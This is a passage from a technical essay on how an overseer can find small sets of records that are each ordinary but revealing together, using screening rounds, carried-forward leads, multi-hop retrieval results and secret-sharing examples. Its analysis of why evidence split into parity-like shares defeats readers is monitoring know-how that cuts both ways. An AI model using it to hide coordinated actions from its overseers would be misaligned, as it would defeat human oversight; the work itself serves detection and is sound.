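The searcher has to know both rates to use such a table. The false-flag rate is easy to estimate because nearly every item is ordinary, so the share that readers flag in the first round is close to α. The hit rate is much harder to estimate because the searcher would need examples of members.

Work on document filters shows how well thresholds work when examples are available. In a *cascade*, a small, cheap model scores every document and passes the uncertain ones to an expensive model. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared four such systems on ten tasks. The small models were generally overconfident, and a threshold that suited one task was unreliable in another, so each task needed its own calibration. Two of the systems, LOTUS and BARGAIN, had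 scores of almost equal quality but set their thresholds differently. BARGAIN's more cautious thresholds met its accuracy target more consistently but sent more documents to the expensive model in every task.

The systems calibrated their thresholds on a tenth of the documents, which the expensive model had labelled. That was practical because the documents they were looking for made up 7% to 85% of each collection. If a collection contains only one pair of interest, a random tenth of it has an 81% chance of containing neither member. Accuracy is also the wrong target for something so rare, because a filter that discards all 10,000 items is right about 99.98% of them. The searcher needs a target for *recall*, the share of true members that the filter keeps. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) describes this as one of its options.

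Real readers may need a much larger pool than the examples so far suggest. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared ways of choosing studies from their titles and abstracts. Two human procedures and two runs of the model GPT-5.4 each kept about 42–45% of the records and found about 82–83% of the eligible ones. If readers of the 10,000 items flagged at those rates, a search for a pair would take about 2,000 readings, still a fifth of the average for random reshuffling, and would keep both members 68% of the time. A search for a triple would take about 82,000 readings and keep all three members 56% of the time. These estimates are probably optimistic, because a screener can judge whether a study is eligible without reading it beside another.

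### Distilled sensing

When members look only slightly more suspicious than other items, no threshold works well in a single round, because one strict enough to exclude most other items also excludes most members. The searcher can instead screen the items several times and combine the evidence.

The method in *Distilled sensing* (Haupt, Castro and Nowak, 2009) is based on the observation that it is often easier to rule out locations with no signal than to find those with one. The searcher has many locations, p, nearly all of them empty. Measuring an empty location returns only noise, which is negative half the time, while measuring a location with a signal returns noise plus a positive amount. The total measuring time is fixed, but the searcher can choose how to divide it.

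In the first stage the searcher measures every location briefly and discards those with negative results. This removes about half the empty locations but few of the signals, because a signal gives a negative result only when the noise outweighs it. The searcher then measures the remaining locations again and repeats the cut. Since each stage has about half as many locations as the one before, the procedure takes about 2p measurements for p locations. If each stage gets three quarters of the previous stage's total measuring time, each remaining location gets about one and a half times as much time as before.

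Haupt, Castro and Nowak (2010), in a longer paper also called *Distilled Sensing*, proved how much this helps. If the searcher measures every location once, for equal time, the signals must grow in strength with √(log p) to be found reliably, where p is the number of locations. With distilled sensing, their strength only has to grow with p, however slowly. In simulations with 16,384 locations and 128 signals, six stages located the signals well at a strength where a single measurement did poorly. At a quarter of that signal-to-noise ratio, distilled sensing still found about 20% of the signals while keeping false discoveries to 5%. For a study of 20,000 genes, the theory suggests the method can work with a signal-to-noise ratio about ten times lower than measuring every gene once would require.

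The theorem allows the searcher to lose a small proportion of the signals. But in a search for a decisive set, losing one member of a pair is as bad as losing both.

A simpler version, described in *On adaptive sensing for high-dimensional signal inference* (Castro and Tánczos, 2018), tests each location until the first negative result and counts it as a signal if it stays positive for a set number of measurements. An empty location takes two measurements on average. Requiring more positive results lets fewer empty locations through but gives a real signal more chances to fail. *Sequential Testing for Sparse Recovery* (Malloy and Nowak, 2012) describes a similar rule that astronomers use to look for extraterrestrial transmissions. They test a frequency up to five times, move on as soon as it falls below a threshold, and refer it to a human operator if it passes all five tests.

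If items have a hit rate of 10%, a searcher who drops every item that a reader fails to flag would lose 90% of them after one round. When flags are weak, the searcher has to keep unflagged items in later rounds and count how many flags each one collects.

### How many rounds a weak signal needs

Suppose every item goes through r rounds. A member collects qr flags on average and an ordinary item collects αr. At the end, the searcher keeps the items with at least qr flags. An ordinary item can reach that number only by luck, and the chance that it does is at most e^(−rD), where

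D(q‖α) = q ln(q/α) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − α))

D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It measures how much evidence one reading gives, on average, that an item with hit rate q is not an ordinary item with flag rate α. It is zero when the rates are equal, so extra rounds achieve nothing, and it grows as they move apart. Scarlett (2018) uses a similar bound in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* to work out how many times to retest each item picked out by a first stage.

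After r rounds, at most about n × e^(−rD) ordinary items remain. They fit into one cluster when this number is b, which happens after

r = ln(n/b) / D(q‖α)

rounds. With a hit rate of 10% and a false-flag rate of 5%, D is 0.0207. Since ln(100) is 4.61, the screening takes about 223 rounds, or 22,300 readings. That is over twice the average for finding a pair by random reshuffling, but only about a fiftieth of the average for a triple.

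| Hit rate, when α = 5% | D(q‖α) | Rounds | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.0010 | 4,640 | 464,000 |
| 10% | 0.0207 | 223 | 22,300 |
| 13% | 0.0477 | 97 | 9,700 |
| 20% | 0.140 | 33 | 3,300 |
| 50% | 0.830 | 6 | 600 |

By this measure, repeated screening needs a hit rate of about 13% to match random reshuffling for a pair. For a triple, it needs only 5.7%, barely above the false-flag rate. When the marginal signal is small, D is roughly proportional to its square, so halving the signal makes the screening about four times as long.

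The formula gives only a rough idea of the chance of success. A member collects qr flags on average, so a cutoff at that number would lose it nearly half the time. The bound on ordinary items is conservative, so the cutoff can be lower. After 223 rounds, keeping every item with at least 20 flags leaves about 88 ordinary items. Each member then has about a 73% chance of surviving, and both members of a pair survive about 53% of the time. Raising each member's chance to about 90% takes about 340 rounds.

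While the whole collection is being screened, the members of a set may also land in the same cluster by chance. Over 223 rounds of random reshuffling, a pair has an 89% chance of sharing a cluster at least once, so the searcher will probably have found it before the flag counts are useful. A triple has only a 2% chance. Readers can flag items while looking for complete sets, so the searcher can keep counts during an ordinary random search and use them only if the search runs long.

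One way to shorten the screening is to stop before the pool fits into a single cluster. At the 10% hit rate, about 111 rounds reduce the collection to ten clusters, and finding a triple among those takes about 1,000 more readings. The total is about 12,200 readings instead of 22,300.

The other is to discard items along the way. Malloy and Nowak showed that if every item gets the same number of readings, that number must grow with the logarithm of the number of items to identify every signal without error. If the searcher can drop items early, the average number of readings per item only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of signals. Most of the reduction comes from ordinary items, which the searcher can rule out after a few readings.

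Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* gives a rule for this. With a hit rate of 10% and a false-flag rate of 5%, the searcher can drop an item after 43 rounds without a flag, allowing it about 13 more rounds for each flag it collects. Each member then has at most a 10% chance of being dropped. An ordinary item lasts about 138 rounds on average, so the screening takes about 13,800 readings, compared with 34,000 for the fixed 340 rounds. The searcher must know q to use this rule, but Malloy and Nowak's own procedure does not need a full description of the signals. It repeatedly discards the items that look most ordinary, which the searcher can do by dropping those with the fewest flags.

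### When readers repeat their mistakes

The calculations for repeated screening assume that every reading is an independent attempt. But a hit rate of 0.9 can mean either that readers flag each member nine times out of ten, or that they always flag nine members out of ten and never flag the tenth. In a single round, a pair survives with a chance of 0.81 in both cases. If the searcher repeats the first round with a new pool, the chance that at least one of the two pools contains the pair rises to 0.96 in the first case. In the second case it stays at 0.81, and further repeats don't raise it.

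False flags can also repeat. Suppose a false-flag rate of 5% means that 5% of ordinary items look suspicious to every reader and the rest never do. The same 500 items will then come back after every round, and the pool will never shrink to one cluster. The formula with D assumes that ordinary items collect many flags only by chance.

Human readers miss some items at random and others consistently. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls and showed them each display twice. If misses were random, the share of targets missed both times would be the product of the two miss rates. If misses depended entirely on the display, it would equal the smaller of the two rates. With clear white letters on a plain background, the misses were almost entirely random. With letters of varying contrast on a noisy background, the result fell between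 the two predictions, and people were especially likely to miss the same faint targets again. Members of a decisive set that look nearly ordinary are more like the faint letters, so repeated screening may work worst for them, even though they need it most.

Li and colleagues also tried to reduce the misses. Neither a dot that jumped around the display nor a square that moved steadily across it made a difference. Drawing a box around every letter helped, mainly with the targets that people would otherwise have missed repeatedly. This suggests asking readers for a verdict on every item in a cluster instead of a list of the suspicious ones, although it slows them down.

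Repeated mistakes are a serious problem with language models because rerunning the same model is so easy. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 rough numerical estimation questions. They separated each model's error into a part shared by all its answers to a question and a part that varied from answer to answer. The shared part typically accounted for about 91% of the variation in error. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by only 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if the answers had been right on average for each question. Estimating a quantity differs from flagging a document, and most of the models were small, but the result shows that rereading documents with the same model may add little.

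In the reading model, an item's neighbours change in every round. This may vary a model's judgement more than repeating the same question would, but it cannot help with an item that the model rates as ordinary whichever items appear with it.

A different model is a better second reader, though not a fully independent one. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 extra attempts. These errors did not become rarer in larger models. However, Llama3.1-70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Other tests found much more overlap between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models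 Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

That last test also shows why the searcher should not decide by majority vote. The majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. In an exam, nobody can tell which model to believe, but the searcher can add an item to the pool if any reader flags it, because later rounds will test it again.

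Pooling the flags from two different models catches more pairs but makes the pool larger. Suppose each model reads all 10,000 items with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-flag rate of 5%, and the second catches half the pair members that the first misses. The chance that both members of a pair reach the pool rises from 0.81 with one model to 0.90 with two. If the models' false flags are independent, the pool nearly doubles to about 975 items, and the search for a pair takes about 300 readings instead of 125.

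## Carrying forward partial leads

Promotion keeps only the items that readers flagged, so it usually loses a decisive set if one member looks ordinary alone. A searcher can instead keep every item and copy the flagged ones into every cluster of the next round. Readers then see each remaining item beside all the flagged ones, and may notice one that looked ordinary in the first round. A *partial lead* is an item, or an incomplete combination of items, that the searcher carries forward because it shows what to look for next.

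### A chain of three

Suppose 10,000 company records include three that together reveal a fraud. Record A is a large payment to an unfamiliar firm, which a careful reader would flag. Record B is a page from a business register that names the firm's owner. The collection has hundreds of such pages, and this one matters only to a reader who has seen the payment. Record C is a staff file in which the purchasing manager lists the firm's owner as next of kin, which is suspicious only alongside the other two records.

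With clusters of 100, the search takes three rounds:

1. The searcher deals the records into 100 clusters, and a reader flags A.
2. The searcher copies A into every cluster. That leaves 99 places for other records, so the remaining 9,999 fill 101 clusters. One of them contains B, and its reader flags it.
3. The searcher copies both A and B into every cluster. The remaining 9,998 records need 103 clusters, and the one that contains C fires.

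The search takes at most 304 readings, while random reshuffling takes 1.03 million on average. Copying puts A beside every other record in one round, whereas random reshuffling takes an average of 101 rounds to bring A and B together.

Promotion would almost always fail here. Suppose readers flag A 90% of the time and wrongly flag an ordinary record 5% of the time. In the first round B and C look like ordinary records, so all three reach the pool only about 0.2% of the time (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05). If readers flag B 90% of the time when A is beside it, copying succeeds 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

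If the first reader misses A, later readers have no reason to pick out B or C, however many rounds follow. A searcher whose leads come to nothing should therefore repeat the first round.

### False leads take up room

Readers will also flag records unrelated to the fraud. If the searcher copies L leads into every cluster, each cluster has room for b − L other items, and a round takes (n − L)/(b − L) readings.

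With 50 false leads as well as A, each cluster has only 49 places left, and the second round takes 204 readings instead of 101. If the searcher keeps all the leads, the third round takes 208, for a total of 512. With 90 false leads, the total is 2,440. The number of readings rises slowly at first, then steeply as the leads fill the cluster.

The searcher can free up some room by dropping leads that were read alongside every other item in a full round without making any of them stand out. If the 50 false leads produce nothing in the second round, the third round needs to carry only A and B and takes 103 readings again. But this is risky, because a reader may have overlooked a lead's partner, or a lead may need to be read with two partners at once before the connection shows.

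More often, there are too many leads to fit in one cluster. With a false-flag rate of 5%, the first round produces about 500, five times what a cluster can hold. The searcher then has to divide them into groups and run a separate round for each. A cluster with g leads and b − g other items tests g × (b − g) pairings between the two, and this number is largest when leads fill half the cluster. Ten groups of 50 leads take about 200 readings each, or 2,000 in all. Including the first round, finding a pair with only one noticeable member takes at most about 2,100 readings, a fifth of the average for random reshuffling.

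A third member greatly increases the number of readings spent on false leads. Each ordinary item has now appeared beside ten groups of leads, so at the same false-flag rate readers will have flagged about 5,000 false pairs. Each pair takes up two places, so a cluster has room for 25 pairs and 50 other items. Testing all the pairs takes about 40,000 readings, which is still only a twenty-fifth of what random reshuffling needs for a triple, but the number of false leads has grown tenfold in one step. It would grow even faster if readers did not record which lead made each new item stand out, because the searcher would then have to try every possible pairing.

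### Known members in every sample

Angluin and Chen use copying in their search for hidden sets. Once FIND-ONE-EDGE finds a member, it includes that member in every later pool. Their algorithm for finding many sets also draws *(χ, p)-samples*, which are random pools that always contain a chosen group of items, χ, and include each remaining item with probability p.

An ordinary random pool contains all r members of a given set with probability p^r. If the items in χ belong to the set, only the other members must be drawn by chance, so the probability rises to p^(r−|χ|), where |χ| is the number of items in χ. In the running example, p is 0.01 for pools of about 100 items. A random pool contains a given triple one time in a million, but one time in 10,000 if it always includes one member of the triple and one time in 100 if it always includes two.

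Dealing out the remaining items is better than sampling them at random when the searcher has only one member left to find. Random sampling takes 100 readings on average to include that member and may take several hundred, but dealing always reaches it within 103.

Angluin and Chen take their groups from complete sets that earlier tests have confirmed, so χ is never a false lead. To keep the known sets out of new pools, they lower p as the number of known sets containing χ grows. In their simpler construction, a search for triples around one known item uses p = 1/4 if the item belongs to one known set and p = 1/8 if it belongs to four.

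Their faster algorithm also draws more samples around groups that have already led to new sets. A searcher with too many leads could similarly give more readings to those that have already made other items stand out.

### Staircases and leaps

Copying works on the fraud because each record makes the next one noticeable. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) precisely describes this kind of structure for neural networks that learn from examples in which every input is +1 or −1 at random. The output depends on only a few of the inputs, and the network has to discover which.

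Suppose first that the output is the product x₁x₂x₃. Whether x₁ is +1 or −1, the product is +1 half the time and −1 half the time. Knowing any two of the inputs doesn't help predict the output either. Prediction requires all three, which makes this a parity function, the subject of the next section.

Now suppose that the output is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Its average is 1 when x₁ is +1 and −1 when x₁ is −1, so x₁ can be detected alone. The average is 0 for either value of x₂, so x₂ cannot. But a learner that has found x₁ can multiply the output by it. Since x₁ times itself is always 1, the result is

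1 + x₂ + x₂x₃

and its average is 2 when x₂ is +1 and 0 when x₂ is −1. Multiplying the original output by x₁x₂ reveals x₃ in the same way. The three inputs behave like records A, B and C.

A function has the *staircase property* if every term with two or more inputs can be turned into another of the function's terms by removing one input. Abbe and colleagues proved that a suitable network, trained one layer at a time, can learn such functions in time that grows polynomially with the number of inputs and terms. They also trained one network design on two functions of 30 inputs. It learned a ten-step staircase almost perfectly but made no useful progress on the product of the ten inputs that the staircase used.

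Some staircases have missing steps. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the gap with a number called the *leap*. It is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds when the terms are ordered to keep the steps as small as possible. This means the leap is the largest number of new items that must come together before any new signal appears.

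- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1.
- x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2, because x₂ and x₃ have to arrive together.
- x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3.

The 2023 paper conjectures that the leap determines how long training takes. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the network slightly after each example. If there are d inputs, the leap is L and the network sees each example only once, the number of steps should grow roughly as d^(L−1), or as d when the leap is 1. With 100 inputs, going from leap 3 to leap 4 would make training take about 100 times as long.

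The proof covers a narrower case, in which the inputs follow a bell curve, the function is built from nested products, and the network has two layers that learn one after the other. The paper also proves that the work required must grow exponentially with the leap for a class of methods that learn only from noisy averages, but this result does not strictly apply to training on one example at a time. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) notes that there is now a proof for leap 2 under ordinary training with small batches, and that a network can sometimes avoid the barrier if it trains on the same examples more than once.

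### Leaps in the running example

The leap is only an analogy for a search through evidence, because these theorems apply to networks, which receive every input in every example, and not to readers, who see 100 items out of 10,000. However, the number of readings a leap requires is easy to calculate in the reading model. If the searcher copies all the known members into every cluster and ℓ new members still have to land in the same cluster, the search takes about m^(ℓ−1) rounds, or m^ℓ readings.

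| Leap | What a perfect reader can notice | Readings for a triple |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A alone, then B beside A, then C beside both | at most 304 |
| 2 | A alone, then B and C only when both are beside A | 10,400 on average |
| 2 | A and B only together, then C beside both | 10,200 on average |
| 3 | Nothing until all three are together | 1.03 million on average |

The two kinds of leap 2 take almost the same work, but the long wait comes at different points. If A is noticeable alone, the searcher has a lead after one round and then waits about 102 rounds for B and C to land in the same cluster as A. If A and B are noticeable only together, the searcher waits a long time for the first lead and then finds C quickly.

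False leads also add more readings when the leap is larger. Fifty false leads roughly double the length of a round. If B and C have to meet by chance, the smaller space also halves the probability that they land in the same cluster. The average for the first kind of leap 2 therefore rises fourfold, to about 42,000 readings.

The searcher can also join leads to one another, instead of only adding new items to a single lead. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026) describe such a procedure in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, for functions whose larger terms combine smaller ones. At each step, the procedure forms products of a few terms it already has, tests only those products, and discards any that are not in the function. Ren, Wang and Lee proved that a deep network can learn such functions efficiently this way.

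Applied to evidence, this makes some very large sets manageable. Suppose eight records form a decisive set, and readers can recognise four particular pairs among them as belonging together. With random reshuffling, it takes about 210 rounds, or 21,000 readings, for every pair to have shared a cluster at least once. The eight records then fit into one cluster. If no pair were recognisable, it would take more than 100 trillion rounds for all eight to land in the same cluster.

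### Following leads from text to text

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson used a chain of this sort to propose a medical treatment. His paper, *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, connected two groups of studies that did not cite each other. One group reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow in the cold, tended to have thick blood and platelets that clumped quickly. The other reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help the patients. Three years later, a small controlled trial by DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah found that it improved tolerance of cold, though only in patients whose syndrome was not caused by another disease.

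Swanson's approach became known as *literature-based discovery*. A reader looking for suspicious items would have flagged none of the studies in either group. But a paper that links Raynaud's syndrome to thick blood gives the searcher something to look up next. A lead can be useful without looking suspicious if it helps the searcher find the matching evidence. Many foods and drugs affect the blood, though, so a lead like this also suggests many false matches.

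Question-answering systems now follow such chains automatically. The answer to a *multi-hop* question depends on several passages, with the first supplying the name needed to find the second. *DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) gives the example of asking where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed his band. *Darlings* is an album by Kevin Drew, who formed his band in Toronto, where the buses leave from the Toronto Coach Terminal. Searching with the original question returns passages about greyhound dogs and a person called Darling. The passage about the bus terminal looks irrelevant until the system has identified the city as Toronto.

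Kang and Li's system, DeFT-RAG, finds one link at a time:

1. A language model writes a single question about the next missing fact, naming everything it asks about.
2. A search engine returns ten passages, and a smaller model keeps up to five that look relevant.
3. The language model answers the question from those passages, and the system adds the question and answer to a table.
4. The smaller model decides whether the table now contains enough to answer the original question. If not, the process repeats, for up to six steps.

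The search engine compares each new question with every passage in the collection, so including "Toronto" in the question has much the same effect as copying a lead into every cluster. It also takes far less work than having a reader go through everything. However, the search engine matches only on similar wording or meaning, so it would miss a partner that didn't resemble the lead in either way.

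The table below compares DeFT-RAG with a single search and with Self-Ask, an older system that asks follow-up questions within one growing prompt. It shows the share of questions in MuSiQue, a standard test, for which the language model received every passage it needed.

| System | Two passages needed | Three | Four | Average words read per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 46% | 7% | 1% | 870 |
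| Self-Ask | 83% | 41% | 14% | 2,590 |
| DeFT-RAG | 76% | 46% | 18% | 390 |

Following leads matters most for longer chains, which a single search almost never completes. Even with this method, the success rate falls quickly as chains get longer. If every link had the same independent chance of being found, a 76% success rate for two passages would imply about 66% for three and 58% for four. The actual rates are 46% and 18%, so either the links in longer chains are harder to find or an early mistake causes later steps to fail.

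DeFT-RAG keeps short answers instead of whole passages, which leaves more room for new material. On 92 questions that needed only one search, Kang and Li found that adding passages helped little unless the unnecessary ones were removed. When they increased the number of passages from five to ten, the share of questions with all the necessary passages rose from 62% to 88%, but accuracy rose only from 62% to 63%. Removing the unnecessary passages from the ten raised accuracy to 79%. They used the test's own labels to choose which passages to remove, so a real system would gain less. The result suggests that false leads do more harm than the calculations above allow for, because those calculations assume that readers recognise a decisive set however much else is in the cluster.

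Short answers, like summaries, may leave out a detail that becomes important later. In *RCER*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a system that rereads all its earlier passages before each new search. They compared it with a version that sees only the newest passages when choosing what to search for. Both versions use all the passages they have collected to produce the final answer. They measured F1, which scores the word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one out of 100. Rereading added 1.0 point on questions with two links, 1.7 on those with three and 6.2 on those with four. In a longer chain, an early passage has more chances to become relevant. The system collected at most 12 passages per question, so rereading them took little compute. A searcher with hundreds of leads would have to choose between keeping a few in full and many as notes.

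Reading in stages may help even when all the evidence is available. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, gave 11 language models chemistry questions that required chains of reasoning with up to four links. The models received exactly the right paragraphs all at once in one condition and had to search for them step by step in another. Their answers were better when they searched, by as much as 25.6 percentage points for one model. Searching also gave them more opportunities to reason and correct themselves, so the order of the evidence may explain only part of the gain.

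### When the first link is wrong or missing

A wrong lead can use up the rest of the search. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trying to find out who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, and the collection contained both facts the agent needed. But the agent settled on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the newspaper, and spent its remaining searches on Nell's marriage.

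On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, an existing search agent gave 551 wrong answers, and in 382 of them it had never retrieved a passage it needed. These cases made up 62% of wrong answers on questions with two links and 81% on questions with four. Wei and colleagues then had the agent keep a list of the sub-questions it had not yet answered, without changing the search engine or the collection. Cases of missing evidence fell from 382 to 234.

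The number of wrong answers fell much less, from 551 to 533. One reason is that the agent often marked a sub-question as answered before it had enough evidence. Wei and colleagues counted those cases as reasoning errors even if a passage was missing, so the fall from 382 to 234 overstates how much more evidence the agent found. A list of open questions still seems worth keeping in a search through clusters, because it helps the searcher remember what each lead was supposed to explain, but somebody has to check each answer before crossing off the question.

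Systems can also discard the right lead. *Corpus-Guided Dual-Path Propagation for Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) examines LinearRAG, a system that decides what to carry forward by comparing sentences with the original question. LinearRAG may drop a necessary link because it has little in common with the question, while carrying forward names that merely appear in relevant sentences. A searcher who keeps only the leads most similar to the original suspicion could make the same mistake.

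One precaution is to reserve part of every step for a fresh search. *HyperProve* (Nguyen Phu, Nguyen Quang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that begins each later step with up to ten facts connected to its earlier findings and up to ten from a new search. It answered 71.6% of MuSiQue questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 64.5% without the links carried over from earlier answers, and to 61.3% without the fresh results. On questions with four links, removing the fresh results reduced accuracy from 49.4% to 34.3%, because the system could get stuck among facts related to a wrong or incomplete lead. Copying leads into clusters avoids this problem as long as every round still includes all the other items. The problem returns if the searcher reduces the number of readings by checking only items that resemble the leads.

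Sometimes two pieces of evidence must be combined even though neither leads to the other. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) sorts a system's errors on multi-hop questions about images into two kinds. In 62% of the errors, the system needed the first answer before it could search for the second. In the other 38%, it had to combine two independent passages, neither of which was enough alone. These percentages describe one system's errors, so they do not show how common each kind of question is.

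All these tests also give the system a question that contains the first lead. The name *Darlings* is enough to start the search for the bus terminal. An overseer who does not yet know that anything is wrong has no such lead, so the chain cannot begin until a reader notices its first item unaided.

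## Why promotion fails when the members look ordinary

Promoting flagged items and copying leads both depend on a reader noticing a first member of the decisive set on its own. In some sets, every member looks ordinary until the whole set is in one cluster, so readers flag members no more often than other items. For these sets, promotion saves no work, and no other way of choosing clusters does much better than random reshuffling.

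### Two bits and their exclusive-or

The simplest example has two bits, A and B, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Their *exclusive-or* is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The last column shows their *conjunction*, which is 1 only if both bits are 1.

| A | B | Exclusive-or | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If someone learns that A is 1, only the last two rows remain possible. The exclusive-or is 1 in one of them and 0 in the other, so its chance of being 1 is still one half. The same is true if they learn that A is 0, or learn B instead, but the two bits together determine the exclusive-or.

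With k bits, the equivalent is the *parity*, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. Someone missing one bit knows nothing about the parity, because that bit flips the answer if it is 1 and leaves it unchanged if it is 0. The product x₁x₂x₃ from the staircase examples is the same function, written with +1 and −1. A *parity-like set* is a decisive set whose proper subsets carry no signal.

Such sets don't have to involve arithmetic. *Chain-of-Sketch* (Lotfi, Fini and colleagues, 2024) tested image-recognition networks on pictures of twelve dots joined by lines. The network has to tell whether the dots form one ring of twelve or two rings of six. Any five dots, with the lines between them, give no information about the answer. When the researchers hid random parts of the pictures during both training and testing, a network could not learn the task once 30% was missing. On ImageNet, a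 standard collection of labelled photographs, where a small patch showing whiskers is good evidence of a cat, the same kind of network still did well with 90% missing.

### Shares of a secret

Cryptographers build parity-like sets on purpose. In *additive secret sharing*, which *Fair and Differentially Private Distributed Frequency Estimation* (2021) defines formally, the owner of a secret number splits it into shares. The owner draws all but one of the shares at random and chooses the last so that they add up to the secret. Suppose the secret is 42 and numbers wrap round after 99, so that 105 counts as 5. The owner draws 17 and 88, which add up to 5, and makes the third share 37 to bring the total to 42.

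Someone who holds 17 and 88 learns nothing about the secret, because the third share could be any number from 0 to 99 and each would give a different secret. Someone who holds 88 and 37 also learns nothing, because the owner drew the missing share at random.

*Size-Independent Survival Bounds for Routing Without a Map* (2026) proves the general result for binary shares by counting. If any share is missing, there are equally many ways to fill in the missing shares for every possible secret, so the known shares favour no secret over another. In the example, a person with one share has 100 ways to fill in the rest for each secret, and a person with two shares has one.

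Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes a more flexible scheme, in which any k pieces out of a larger number reveal the secret and k − 1 pieces reveal nothing. For k = 2, the pieces are points on a straight line, and the secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. One point is consistent with every possible height. Spare pieces protect the owner against losses but also make the secret easier for a searcher to find. If any two of five pieces are enough, the collection contains ten pairs that reveal the secret instead of one, and random reshuffling takes about ten rounds instead of 101.

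A reader would probably still flag a share that appeared as a page of random digits among invoices, which would give the searcher a marginal signal. Shares stay hidden only among items that normally contain something random, such as payment references or the noise in a graph. Schön's first two graphs were close to a pair of hidden shares, because the noise in each curve was as irregular as noise should be.

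### Conjunctions

Most combinations of evidence are conjunctions, which are decisive only when all their members are present. With many cases to compare, each member of a conjunction shows some connection to the outcome by itself. Suppose a factory press runs only while an operator holds down two buttons, and each button is down half the time, independently of the other. The press runs half the time when the left button is down and never when it is up, so an observer who watched only that button would soon suspect a connection.

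A staircase light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, the light is on half the time whether the bottom switch is up or down. A record of only the bottom switch and the light would show no connection between them, however long it was.

Suppose one record shows that a manager was on leave on 3 March, and another is an invoice with her signature from that day. Together they suggest a forgery, but each looks ordinary alone, like hundreds of others in the collection. The searcher has only this one collection, which always contains both records, so there are no other cases to compare it with. Each record therefore reveals no more about the forgery by itself than a single bit reveals about a parity.

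The searcher can still vary which records appear together. If each pool holds half the collection, a pool fires about a quarter of the time, but half the time if it includes the leave record, just like the press. Group testing can exploit this difference when pool size is unlimited. A cluster of 100 fires once in 10,100 readings on average, and once in 101 if it includes the leave record. This ratio is much larger, but it doesn't help the search because the difference only appears once a cluster fires, and the first cluster to fire already contains the pair.

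### Promotion when flags are uninformative

Suppose a reader who sees part of a decisive set has no reason to treat its members differently from other items. The hit rate q then equals the false-flag rate α, so the set's members are no more likely than other items to reach the pool. If flags are independent, all k members reach it with probability α^k. With a false-flag rate of 5%, that is 1 in 400 for a pair and 1 in 8,000 for a triple.

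Promotion also makes the remaining search 400 or 8,000 times shorter, so the two effects cancel. Finding a set in a pool that contains it takes about (αm)^k readings. The searcher needs about 1/α^k pools before one contains the set, and each pool requires a new first round of m readings. Even if the searcher wastes no time on the wrong pools beyond that average, the total is

(m + (αm)^k) / α^k = m/α^k + m^k

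The second term is the number of readings that random reshuffling takes, and the first is the number of extra readings. For a pair in the running example, the total is 40,000 + 10,000 = 50,000 readings. For a triple, it is about 1.8 million.

This formula counts only sets that the searcher finds in a pool. A first round also has a 1 in 101 chance of bringing a pair together, and including these successes lowers the average. If the searcher reads each pool once and then starts again with new flags, the search takes about 10,100 readings on average, the same as random reshuffling. If the searcher shuffles each pool 14 times, as in the earlier stopping rule, the average rises to about 13,800. Most of the extra readings go into pools that do not contain the pair.

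Starting again helps only if readers flag different items the next time. If they always flag the same 5%, then in 399 cases out of 400 at least one member of the pair never reaches a pool.

The hit rate can even be lower than the false-flag rate, since someone who plants evidence may try to make it look duller than the rest. A searcher who knew this could discard the flagged items, but 95% of the items would remain, and the work of finding a pair would fall by only about a tenth.

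A very small positive signal is not much better. If the false-flag rate is 5% and the hit rate is below about 5.7%, repeated screening is slower than random reshuffling, even for a triple.

### A limit on every choice of clusters

A searcher could use readers' reports in many other ways, such as copying certain items into many clusters, ranking items by score, or asking a language model to plan each cluster from everything the readers have written so far. For a parity-like set, none of these methods can beat random reshuffling by more than a factor of about two on average. The proof has three steps.

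1. Until a cluster fires, the reports contain no clue to the set beyond the fact that no cluster so far has held all of it. No reader has seen the complete set, and a reader who sees only part of it makes the same remarks, with the same probabilities, as if those items were ordinary.
2. The searcher might as well have planned the clusters in advance. Imagine fixing every random choice, by searcher and readers alike, before the search begins. The first reports are then the same wherever the set is, provided that no cluster fires, so the searcher's next cluster is the same too, and so on. The whole strategy amounts to a fixed list that the searcher follows until a cluster fires.
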